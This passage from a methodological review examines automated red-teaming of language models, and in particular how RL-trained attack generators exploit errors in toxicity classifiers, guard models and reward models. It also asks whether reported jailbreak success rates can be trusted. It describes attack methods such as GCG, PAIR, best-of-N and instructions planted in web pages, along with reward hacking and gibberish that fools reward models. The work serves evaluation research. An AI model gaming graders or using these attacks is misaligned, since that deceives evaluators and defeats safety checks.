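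Refusals often repeat the request, so these replies contained words for harming and killing. Lee and colleagues also define the grader's score over the prompt and reply together, so the prompt's wording may have contributed.

Two other reinforcement-learning methods exploited RoBERTa in the same way on Llama 2 and Gemma, so the problem wasn't specific to one training algorithm. The evidence is still limited, because four selected examples don't show how much of the generator's output exploited the classifier.

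Llama Guard avoided this mistake, but it then both supplied the reward and measured success. By its classifications, the finished generator succeeded against Gemma 85% of the time, and the same prompts succeeded against ten other models between 23% and 77% of the time. Lee and colleagues take this transfer as a sign that the models share weaknesses. Transfer alone can't establish that, because if a prompt draws a refusal that Llama Guard wrongly flags, it might well count as a success against every model that refuses in similar words.

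### What agreement between classifiers leaves open

In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) checked whether their generator had overfitted to its grader. The grader was also a RoBERTa hate-speech classifier from Vidgen's project. They scored Dolly's replies with two other toxicity classifiers, whose scores had correlations of 0.95 and 0.92 with RoBERTa's.

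These figures make it unlikely that the generator had mainly found errors specific to RoBERTa. They don't rule out that it had found errors all three classifiers make, such as flagging harmless mentions of a slur. For example, if 50% of the variance in each classifier's scores came from true harm, 45% from errors they share and 5% from errors of their own, any two classifiers would have a correlation of 0.95, but each would have a correlation of only 0.71 with true harm.

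GPT-4 is a better check because it is a different kind of grader. Hong and colleagues had it label 3,000 replies from each red-teaming method. Against those labels, they report a precision of 0.71, a recall of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.81 for RoBERTa, and describe these figures as near one. A precision of 0.71 means that GPT-4 labeled 29% of the replies RoBERTa flagged as non-toxic, even though it was instructed to label as toxic any text that could make anyone uncomfortable.

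The true figure may be worse. In the accompanying table, both graders called 23.6% of replies toxic, RoBERTa alone flagged another 20.9%, and GPT-4 alone flagged 3.6%. Measured against GPT-4, RoBERTa's precision on toxic replies would then be 53% and its recall 87%, so either the table's labels or the published figures are wrong. Hong and colleagues also pooled the methods' results in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether precision was lower for trained generators than for untrained ones, as we would expect if training had taught them to exploit the grader's mistakes.

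Hong and colleagues' experiment on Llama 2 looks much more like exploitation. It used another RoBERTa classifier, this one trained on ToxiGen, the collection of mostly implicit hate about minority groups. The generator found 196 prompts whose replies this classifier flagged, and the paper presents those replies as toxic output from a model with heavy safety training. Nearly all the printed replies are odd but harmless. When asked how to tell whether a cat is a good friend, Llama 2 answered that cats can't be friends because they aren't sentient, and the classifier gave that reply a 98.7% probability of being toxic. One reply could fairly be called insulting because it denies that a Chinese cook could have done anything important.

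Many ToxiGen statements make calm, negative generalisations about a group, so the classifier may have reacted to sentences about what cats, dogs or children can't do. The run probably produced about 40,000 prompts, so a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 200 would account for all 196.

Hong and colleagues also asked 16 people to spend five minutes each trying to get toxic replies from Llama 2. None of their 100 attempts scored above 0.5, which the researchers see as evidence that automated red-teaming is strong. Another explanation is that the people were looking for toxic replies, whereas the generator was trained to get high scores. People would have little reason to ask about the size of a dog's litter, but the reply to that question scored 0.67.

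### A separate test for each goal

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) warn in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that an automated red team can succeed by finding weaknesses in the grader instead of the tested model. In their method, developed at OpenAI, a language model first writes a goal for each attack, such as getting an explanation of embezzlement, and a yes-or-no question about whether the tested model's reply achieves it. During training, another language model answers the question, and its probability of "yes" becomes a reward.

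A harmless reply that mentions slurs would score low on such a test because it doesn't explain embezzlement. But in the experiment on unsafe replies from GPT-4 Turbo, the goal-specific test supplied only half of the reward for success, and OpenAI's moderation endpoint supplied the other half. The table gives success rates by each measure.

| Training reward | By the moderation endpoint | By the goal-specific test |
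|---|---|---|
| Moderation score only | 96% | 0% |
| Moderation score with novelty bonuses | 69% | 1% |
| Both graders, single attempts | 89% | 15% |
| Both graders, a series of varied attempts | 79–86% | 3% |

A reply can miss its assigned goal and still be harmful in some other way, so the gap in the first row doesn't mean that 96% of the replies were harmless. But even the generators trained with both graders rarely achieved their goals. Beutel and colleagues found that these generators optimized mostly for the moderation score and little for the goal-specific test.

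This is partly because the two scores were averaged. A reply with a moderation score of 1 and a goal score of 0 averages 0.5, so the generator still gets a sizable reward when it ignores the goal. Multiplying the scores would reduce that reply's reward to 0, but it would also make rewards rarer early in training. Beutel and colleagues multiplied the other parts of their reward so that the generator couldn't neglect any of them, and they mention that these two scores could be multiplied too.

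They also trained generators to plant instructions in web pages, for example to make the tested model include a particular link in its answer. The goal-specific test was the only reward for success, and the success rate rose from 2% to between 32% and 42%. The same kind of test measured that rate, so any of the test's mistakes that the generator had learned to exploit would also count as successes. Such mistakes are less likely here because it is much easier to judge whether a reply contains a link than whether it is toxic. Beutel and colleagues report only anecdotal evidence that narrower tests reduce exploitation, and they call it an open problem.

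### Do diversity terms spread the search over failures or errors?

All three studies change the reward or the training objective to keep the generator from repeating one successful prompt. Hong and colleagues add novelty bonuses, which are higher when a prompt shares few word sequences with earlier prompts and when its embedding is far from theirs. They also add an entropy bonus, which keeps the generator's word choices more random. Against the chatbots Vicuna and GPT-3.5, their method found about 50,000 different prompts whose replies scored above 0.9, while rival methods found about 500 in most runs.

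The novelty bonuses depend only on the prompt, so they reward a new way to trigger a false positive as much as a new way to get a toxic reply. The Llama 2 prompts about cats, dogs, cooks and children are different questions, but they may all have exploited the same mistake by the grader. Novelty bonuses can also help, because they reward the generator for trying something else once it has used up the variations on one mistake.

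Lee and colleagues instead use a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a training method that aims to sample each prompt in proportion to its reward. In the invented example, if the reward were simply the flag rate, type A would make up one-third of the prompts. The grader would flag 50% of replies, and 10% of replies would be truly toxic. That 10% is far better than the 1.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning but worse than the 15% before training.

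Their actual reward is much steeper. It raises the geometric mean of the grader's scores for five replies to the tenth power, then multiplies the result by the prompt's probability under the starting model. A prompt whose replies all score 0.9 therefore gets about 360 times the weight of an equally probable prompt whose replies all score 0.5. If the first prompt's replies are false positives and the second's are real but veiled insults, the generator will hardly ever produce the second prompt.

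Lee and colleagues warn that too steep a reward can lead to strange text that only the classifier rates as toxic. The probability term discourages such text, but fluent prompts can still exploit the classifier, and the four that Llama 2 refused were fluent. In a second stage, they retrain the starting model on every sufficiently natural prompt that scored above 0.7, giving each equal weight regardless of its score. Any false positives among them also become training examples.

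Beutel and colleagues reward variety of style. The generator makes several attempts at one goal, and each attempt earns more if it differs from the earlier ones. So that a mere change of topic doesn't count, they remove from each attempt's embedding the directions that represent the goals:

$$\phi_{\text{style}}(p)=\phi(p)-\phi(p)P$$

Here $\phi(p)$ is the embedding of prompt $p$, and $P$ projects it onto the space spanned by the goals' embeddings. The reward is 1 minus the similarity between what remains after subtracting this projection and the most similar earlier attempt. This raised measured style variety to 0.48, from 0.38 with a reward for any difference between attempts. The goals come from a separate list, which should discourage the generator from asking only about the subject that the grader handles worst. But the generators largely ignored the goal-specific test, so assigned goals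 don't guarantee a spread of subjects. A generator can also still find several styles that fool the same grader.

A generator can exploit a diversity measure too. Beutel and colleagues found that adding arbitrary text to a prompt was an easy way to make it look different, so they penalised long prompts. *Active Attacks* reports that prompts from Lee's method had widely spaced embeddings but fell mostly into a few categories of harm. The paper prints three of these prompts, and all three ask how to find where someone lives.

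None of these terms separates real failures from grader errors. They push the generator to vary its outputs within whatever the grader rewards, so they are most useful when high scores usually mean real harm. With a poor grader, they make the generator less likely to spend the whole run repeating one false positive, but the varied results may look more convincing than they are.

### Retraining the tested model during the search

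*Active Attacks* also tries to increase variety, but does so by changing the tested model. After each round of attacks, the researchers fine-tune that model to refuse the successful prompts, then restart the generator from its original weights. Prompts that worked before should now receive little reward, which pushes the new generator to find different ones. Prompts from this method succeeded 31.28% of the time against a model trained to refuse the GFlowNet's prompts. In the reverse test, the GFlowNet's prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time.

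Whether retraining the tested model removes a grader error depends on the kind of reply that triggers it. If the grader wrongly flags a harmless answer, the model learns to refuse the question, which may remove the false positive but makes the model less useful. If the grader wrongly flags refusals, as RoBERTa did, more refusal training changes almost nothing, and the prompt keeps earning a high score. Retraining can therefore remove real failures while leaving this kind of exploit in place.

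Llama Guard 2 supplied the rewards, measured the success rates and defined the categories in the main experiments, so the 31.28% could include its mistakes. Two of the three sample prompts in the study's introduction are questions about whether it is wrong to want to hurt people and whether it is wrong to dislike someone of another race. A model could answer both harmlessly, and the table of sample prompts doesn't include the replies. The retrained model kept its scores on six general benchmarks, including mathematics and common sense, but those benchmarks don't measure how often it refuses harmless questions.

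They also replaced Llama Guard 2 with another guard model, HarmAug-Guard, and the method again beat the GFlowNet, by 87.35% to 82.03%. The new grader apparently both trained the generators and judged the results, so the experiment shows that the method works with another reward but doesn't show that its successes are real. The 87.35% and its margin of error also match those in a separate table for the experiment with the original grader, which suggests a copying mistake.

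### Testing with a grader the generator never trained on

A held-out grader is one whose scores are not used in training. In *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) followed earlier studies in using one for their final tests, and they note that it can limit reward exploitation. Their generator, DialTree, talks with the tested model for up to five turns and, during training, tries several continuations at each turn. It earns a reward of 1 if HarmAug-Guard scores any reply above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

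For the final results, GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. DialTree succeeded 81.5% of the time on average across 12 models, 44 percentage points above the best earlier method. The reinforcement-learning stage improved the success rate on all 12. This is good evidence that the generator learned more than mistakes peculiar to HarmAug-Guard, since learning only those mistakes shouldn't have raised GPT-4o's ratings like this.

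It is weaker evidence against mistakes that both graders make. Guo and colleagues had three people rate 132 replies from 30 conversations, and the raters' agreement with GPT-4o had a Cohen's kappa of 0.747. That is fairly high for judgments of harm, but a random sample can include many obvious refusals. Exploitation would show up mainly among the replies that both graders label harmful, so those are the most important to check.

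Some of these replies are hard even for people to classify. In one case study, the generator hid a plan for bank fraud behind a request for a routine security notice, and GPT-4o scored the reply 5. A real bank could send much the same notice. The reply counts as a failure because of the generator's purpose, which the tested model was never given.

A direct way to measure exploitation is to give both graders the same replies at several points in training. If the training grader flags 20% of replies at first and 60% later, while the held-out grader stays at 15%, most of the apparent progress comes from exploitation. If both rates rise together, the generator may still be exploiting mistakes that the two graders share.

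### Nonsense with top marks

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, show how far optimisation can move a grader's scores from human judgment. They attacked reward models, which score the quality of replies so that developers can train chatbots on the scores. One of the models they attacked ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They had a language model write replies, then turned the text into gibberish by replacing each token with another according to a fixed rule. They trained the language model with reinforcement learning, using only the reward model's scores.

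| Text scored by the top-ranked reward model | Average score | Beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | -3.42 | 0% |
| Scrambled replies before training | -18.15 | 1.1% |
| Scrambled replies after training | 43.78 | 100% |

The reward model gave ordinary nonsense low scores, so it would have appeared safe in a test on random text, and only the search found the nonsense that scored high. A second scrambling rule also worked, beating GPT-5's answers 97.6% of the time. The attacks also succeeded against another reward model.

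A red-team generator has less freedom than this because it writes only the prompt. The tested model writes the reply, and most chatbots answer in normal sentences. Most red-teaming methods also use a drift penalty, which Zhang and colleagues did not. Their result therefore doesn't mean that toxicity graders will reward gibberish in practice, but it does show that a high rank on a benchmark of ordinary text is weak evidence of how a grader will perform once a generator has trained against it.

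Researchers have begun to look for such weaknesses deliberately. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model, the Hacker, to earn high scores from a reward model while a second, the Auditor, estimates whether each reply is actually good. The Hacker loses reward when the Auditor flags a reply as likely exploitation, so it has to exploit less obvious mistakes in the reward model.

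*HARVE* (2026) instead introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good reply and a flawed one of similar length, structure and tone. The flaws include citing false authority and hiding an error behind polished writing. The paper's method finds the reward model's internal patterns associated with wrongly preferred replies and removes their influence from the final scoring step. Because the flawed replies are fluent, the benchmark tests for plausible-looking exploits and would miss the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found.

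## How far can reported attack success rates be trusted?

When real failures are rare, most of a grader's flags can be wrong even if it seldom makes mistakes. Suppose a tested model writes 10,000 replies, of which 10 are toxic, and the grader catches 90% of toxic replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It flags 9 toxic replies and about 100 harmless ones, so about 8% of the flagged replies are toxic. The red team reports a success rate of about 1.1%, when the true rate is 0.1%.

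A grader's precision can change with how often the tested model fails, even if the grader stays the same. The table applies the same error rates to tested models that fail more often.

| Toxic replies in 10,000 | Replies flagged | Precision | Reported rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 109 | 8% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 189 | 48% | 1.9% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 91% | 9.9% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 4,550 | 99% | 45.5% | 50% |

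A developer already near the top of the table will find it hard to see further progress. If new safety training cuts the number of toxic replies from 10 to 1, the reported rate falls only from 1.09% to 1.01%.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Let $r$ be the grader's recall and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of harmless replies that it flags. If the true rate is $\alpha$, the reported rate $A$ will on average be

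$$A=r\alpha+f(1-\alpha)\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \alpha=\frac{A-f}{r-f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published the second formula in 1978 for screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models that mark answers as correct or incorrect, and the arithmetic is the same for harmful and harmless replies. People have to label a sample of replies first to estimate $r$ and $f$, which aren't known in advance. In one of the paper's examples, a grader with a false-positive rate of 30% flags 30% of what it grades, so the corrected estimate is zero. Even then, getting a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide takes about 200 human labels.

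That is far too coarse for rare failures. In the example with 10 toxic replies, the formula recovers the true rate of 0.1% only if the red team knows that $f$ is exactly 1%. If the team had measured 0.9%, the estimate would double to 0.2%, and if it had measured 1.1%, the estimate would be slightly below zero. To measure $f$ with a standard error of 0.1 points, people would have to label nearly 10,000 harmless replies. Reading the 109 flagged replies and counting the toxic ones takes much less work.

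Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, recommends a correction of this simpler kind, which multiplies the reported rate by the grader's precision. This removes the false positives, but it leaves out harmful replies that the grader missed. Gao tested four graders on 596 replies with labels from three human annotators each. One was the HarmBench classifier, and the others were small general models acting as LLM judges. The published precision and recall figures imply that 270 of the replies (45.3%) were harmful, and that the graders would have reported these success rates:

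| Grader | Precision | Recall | Reported rate | Rate × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 52.9% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The same replies can give an attack success rate of 3% or 53%, depending on the grader. Multiplying the measured rate by the grader's precision brings the HarmBench classifier's figure within about one percentage point of the true rate, but moves the other three graders' figures further from it. Gao notes that this correction doesn't fix low recall. The three LLM judges all used the same untuned prompt, so their recall probably isn't typical of LLM judges.

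A precision figure also can't be carried over from one test to another. The HarmBench classifier's precision of 0.835 comes from a set in which nearly half of the replies were harmful. The classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 1,600 of the 10,000 replies in the first example, and its precision would be below 1%.

A reported success rate of zero limits the true rate only if the judge's recall is known. If a red team knew that its judge's recall was 20%, then no flags in 10,000 replies would make a true rate above about 0.15% unlikely. But recall varies with the kind of harm, and it is unknown for a kind that nobody has labelled. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied a judge that monitored transaction agents and missed most of their faults, goes slightly too far in arguing that a zero from such a judge puts no limit on the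 true rate unless people have independently labelled data. Eiras and colleagues, whose judges missed more harm when it was presented as a story, also warn that a low success rate may not show that a model is robust.

### People read 6,642 flagged replies

These graders did much worse in the largest human check than in Gao's. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to run five attacks on four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27B Gemma and Qwen 3 32B.

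Direct prompting sends the unchanged request several times. GCG searches for a string of tokens that makes the model more likely to start its reply by agreeing. GCG-REINFORCE does the same but uses a grader's scores to guide the search. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request. Best-of-N makes random changes to the characters in the request, collects up to 10,000 replies and keeps the one a grader rates most harmful.

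Most of the replies were refusals, and labelling them all would have cost too much. The researchers therefore scored every reply with StrongREJECT, a grader that rates harmfulness from 0 to 1, and had people label only those above 0.5. They labelled 2,370 replies themselves and paid workers to label 4,272. Labellers saw the original request and rated the reply from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. They rated willingness to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work in practice could still count as harmful.

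The paper's percentages don match its counts. It reports 1,437 harmful replies as "78%" and 5,205 harmless ones as "22%", but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The percentages are almost certainly swapped. The paper also states that the number of replies falls as the rating rises from 1 to 5, in which case the two harmless ratings must cover at least two-fifths of the replies, so the harmless share can't be 22%. The abstract on the website of ICML, the conference that accepted the paper, gives the same total without the breakdown. If the harmful share is 22%, nearly four in five of the replies that StrongREJECT flagged were harmless.

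Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other graders, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, on 2,746 of the replies, half harmful and half harmless for every combination of model and attack. The graders' average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a caption, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy varied with the model and attack. On direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier correctly graded about 45% of the replies from Llama and 58% of those from the larger Gemma.

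Moving JailJudge's threshold wouldn't have helped on the Llama replies. Its AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the attacks, so it ranked harmful replies above harmless ones little better than chance.

### What the filter did to the result

Gao found that the HarmBench classifier was right 90% of the time. Most of the gap between this and Schwinn's result probably comes from how the two studies chose their replies. Schwinn's labellers saw only replies that StrongREJECT had already scored as harmful. That excluded the plain refusals that any grader gets right, and the only harmless replies left were ones that StrongREJECT had wrongly scored as harmful.

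A hypothetical run shows how large this effect can be. An attack produces 10,000 replies, 300 of them harmful. The first grader flags 220 of the harmful replies and 780 harmless ones. A second grader gives the same verdicts.

| Replies used to test the second grader | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 91% |
| The 1,000 flagged replies | 22% |
| 220 harmful and 220 harmless flagged replies | 50% |

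The second grader is 91% accurate on the whole run but no better than chance on the balanced sample. So the study supports the claim that when StrongREJECT has flagged a reply, these four graders add little information about whether the flag is right. It doesn't support its broader claim that judges do only slightly better than chance in adversarial safety evaluations. The sample behind Gao's 90% isn't neutral either, because the replies came from the set that the classifier's developers used to validate it.

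The narrower claim still matters a lot, because every success a red team reports is a flagged reply. A grader that correctly passes thousands of refusals may have excellent overall accuracy even if most of the replies it flags are not real successes.

The study does not measure harm that StrongREJECT missed. Nobody labelled the replies it scored below 0.5, so its recall is unknown, and the researchers' correction can only lower a success rate. Any polite or indirect harm in those replies would raise the true rates, possibly by different amounts for different attacks.

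The 1978 formula is also unusable in practice when accuracy is this close to chance. On a balanced sample, accuracy is the average of $r$ and $1-f$, so the denominator $r-f$ equals twice the accuracy minus 1. At 57% accuracy the denominator is 0.14, and a one-point error in the reported rate becomes an error of about seven points in the corrected rate. At 51% accuracy, it becomes an error of 50 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of the same instability.

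### Best-of-N falls from first to last

Most evaluations count an attack as successful on a request if the grader flags any of its replies. This favours attacks that collect many replies. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent. If an attack draws 10,000 harmless replies to one request, the chance that the grader flags at least one is $1-0.999^{10{,}000}$, or 99.995%. An attack that did this for every request would have a reported success rate of nearly 100%, even against a model that never produced anything harmful.

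Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's success rate by the grader's precision on replies to that attack. In the case they highlight, best-of-N had the highest reported rate but the lowest corrected rate, so someone comparing the attacks without human labels would have concluded that it was the best.

The size of the fall depends on when the attack stops. Multiplying by precision is right if there is one flagged reply per request, but best-of-N can carry on and collect more. If each flagged reply has a probability $p$ of being harmful, all $N$ of them are harmless with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance that at least one is harmful is

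$$1-(1-p)^N$$

At the study's overall figure of $p=0.22$, a single flagged reply has a 22% chance of being actually harmful. The chance that at least one is harmful rises to 71% with five flagged replies and 92% with ten, and passes 95% with 13. This is why Schwinn and colleagues advise collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

The formula assumes that the flagged replies to a request are independent, which they probably aren't. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer to a question about locks will tend to flag the next one too. In the extreme case, the flagged replies are all harmful for 22% of requests and all harmless for the other 78%, so the chance that at least one is harmful stays at 22% however many the attack collects. The real figure for five replies is between 22% and 71%. The value of $p$ also differs between attacks. Extra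 flagged replies are more useful if a person reads them, because one clearly harmful reply is enough to show that the attack succeeded on that request.

Human ratings of harmfulness also changed little as the attacks progressed, including for GCG-REINFORCE, which optimises against a grader, much like the generators in the previous section. The researchers point out that their filter contributed to this by removing most refusals at every stage. An attack that mainly turned refusals into answers would therefore show no progress in the remaining responses.

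### Panels of graders agree on the same mistakes

If graders made unrelated mistakes, a vote would cancel many of them out. Schwinn and colleagues measured agreement among the graders as

$$S=1+q\log_2 q+(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the share of graders that call a reply harmful. $S$ is 1 when they are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly. For several of the 100 requests, the graders were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. Averaging their scores didn't produce a clear correlation with human ratings either.

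Another test measured the fourth grader's accuracy on replies that the other three all got wrong. If the graders' mistakes were unrelated, its accuracy would have stayed near its usual level, a little above 50%. Instead, it fell to as low as 17%.

The filter exaggerates this as well, because it selected harmless replies that one grader had wrongly flagged as harmful, and similar graders are likely to make the same mistakes. A panel would look better on unfiltered replies. But the test is fair for red teams that add graders to remove the first one's false positives, as they often do.

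The researchers also offer a partial remedy, a subset of 41 requests on which the graders' accuracy averaged 70%. That figure is probably too high, because they chose requests on which the graders had been highly accurate and seem to have measured the 70% on the same replies. A benchmark of easily graded requests would also tend to leave out subtle harms, such as propaganda.

### When can two success rates be compared?

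A comparison of attack success rates can be invalid even if the grader is perfect. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) also require that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing, and that each rate estimate its quantity accurately.

Their example of the first condition is an earlier study that reported success rates on Llama 2 of 89% for the Generation Exploitation attack and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation drew 392 replies to each request, using 49 sampling settings, and submitted the most promising one to the grader. GCG drew only one reply. If a single reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is $1-0.99^{392}$, or 98%. The two success rates measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that Generation Exploitation is the better attack.

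Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of that study, drawing 49 replies per request at each temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are). The success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 rose steadily with temperature. The added randomness spread the chance of success over more requests without raising the average. For example, if an attack works 40% of the time on one request and never on another, the average is 20%, and with 49 tries it succeeds on only one of the two. If it works 20% of the time on both, the average is the same, but with 49 tries it almost certainly succeeds on both.

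They also sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 and sampled 50 replies to each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged harmful. The study that had supplied the requests reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods and under 60% for many of the others. The two studies' graders weren't identical, and some of the 83% may be false positives, since 50 replies give a grader more chances to make a mistake. Still, a new attack that needs dozens of attempts should have to do better than sending the unaltered request that many times.

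Some of the 160 requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in the political activities category against OpenAI's policy and found that complying would clearly break it in one case, would be borderline in seven and would be fine in two. A model that answers such requests has a high reported attack success rate even if its answers are harmless.

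The second condition fails when the grader makes different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe models, each producing 50 harmful replies in 100. The grader is 80% accurate on both. The error rates below follow from their figures.

| | Harmful replies flagged | Harmless replies flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 38 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 46% |
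| Model B | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60% |

Model B looks considerably less safe, although only the grader's mistakes differ. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study where this happened in practice: two graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for harm, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Graders' error rates can also differ between attacks, since attacks that append meaningless strings may draw confused replies that graders wrongly flag.

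*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that one human-labelled sample can in principle correct the rates of many models, provided that the grader's error rates are the same for all of them. The coin-flip study found that accuracy varied by model, by attack and by the combination of the two, which limits how widely one sample can be reused. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want the grader's performance reported separately for each combination of model and attack, which requires more labels. Five attacks on four models make 20 combinations, which need 4,000 labels at 200 per combination.

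Rates from different organisations are even harder to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no safety protocol that developers apply consistently across the leading models. Developers differ in the attacks they assume, the number of attempts they allow and the grader they use.

### Perspective as a changing yardstick

Comparisons over time also need a grader that stays the same, but Perspective has changed. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2023 rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts also changed the order of the 37 models in the toxicity ranking of HELM, a widely used benchmark. The order would have stayed the same if the update had lowered every model's measured toxicity in the same proportion, so it must have affected some models' replies more than others, as in the example of models A and B.

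A red team can avoid this problem by saving its old replies and scoring them again alongside the new ones. With Perspective, this will be possible only until the service closes at the end of 2026, and Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service. After that, researchers will still be able to score saved replies with a different grader, but they won't be able to rescore the replies behind a published rate if nobody saved them.

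Researchers also used Perspective both as the classifier being tested and as the standard for testing. Of the 223 papers that Hartmann and colleagues sorted by use, 83 evaluated Perspective, often on benchmarks whose labels came from the annotation scheme behind its training data. Agreement with such a benchmark shows that Perspective learned the scheme, but not that the scheme captures toxicity. Other researchers used Perspective's scores as training labels for new models, then evaluated those models with Perspective or with benchmarks it had labelled.

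This kind of circularity can hide evasion. Suppose Perspective misses 30 of 100 toxic texts, and a red team confirms toxicity with a second classifier trained on Perspective's labels. If the second classifier repeats 27 of those mistakes, the red team will count three evasions instead of 30. The two classifiers will agree almost perfectly, and the red team could easily mistake that agreement for confirmation.

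The available replacements share some of these faults. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. The name of OpenAI's moderation endpoint always refers to the latest model, which can change without notice. Guard models such as Llama Guard have downloadable weights, but their verdicts depend on a written policy that each user can alter. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both a fixed, citable version and a clear statement of what it measures. A red team can easily give a guard model a fixed, citable version by keeping a copy of the weights and publishing the exact policy text with its results.
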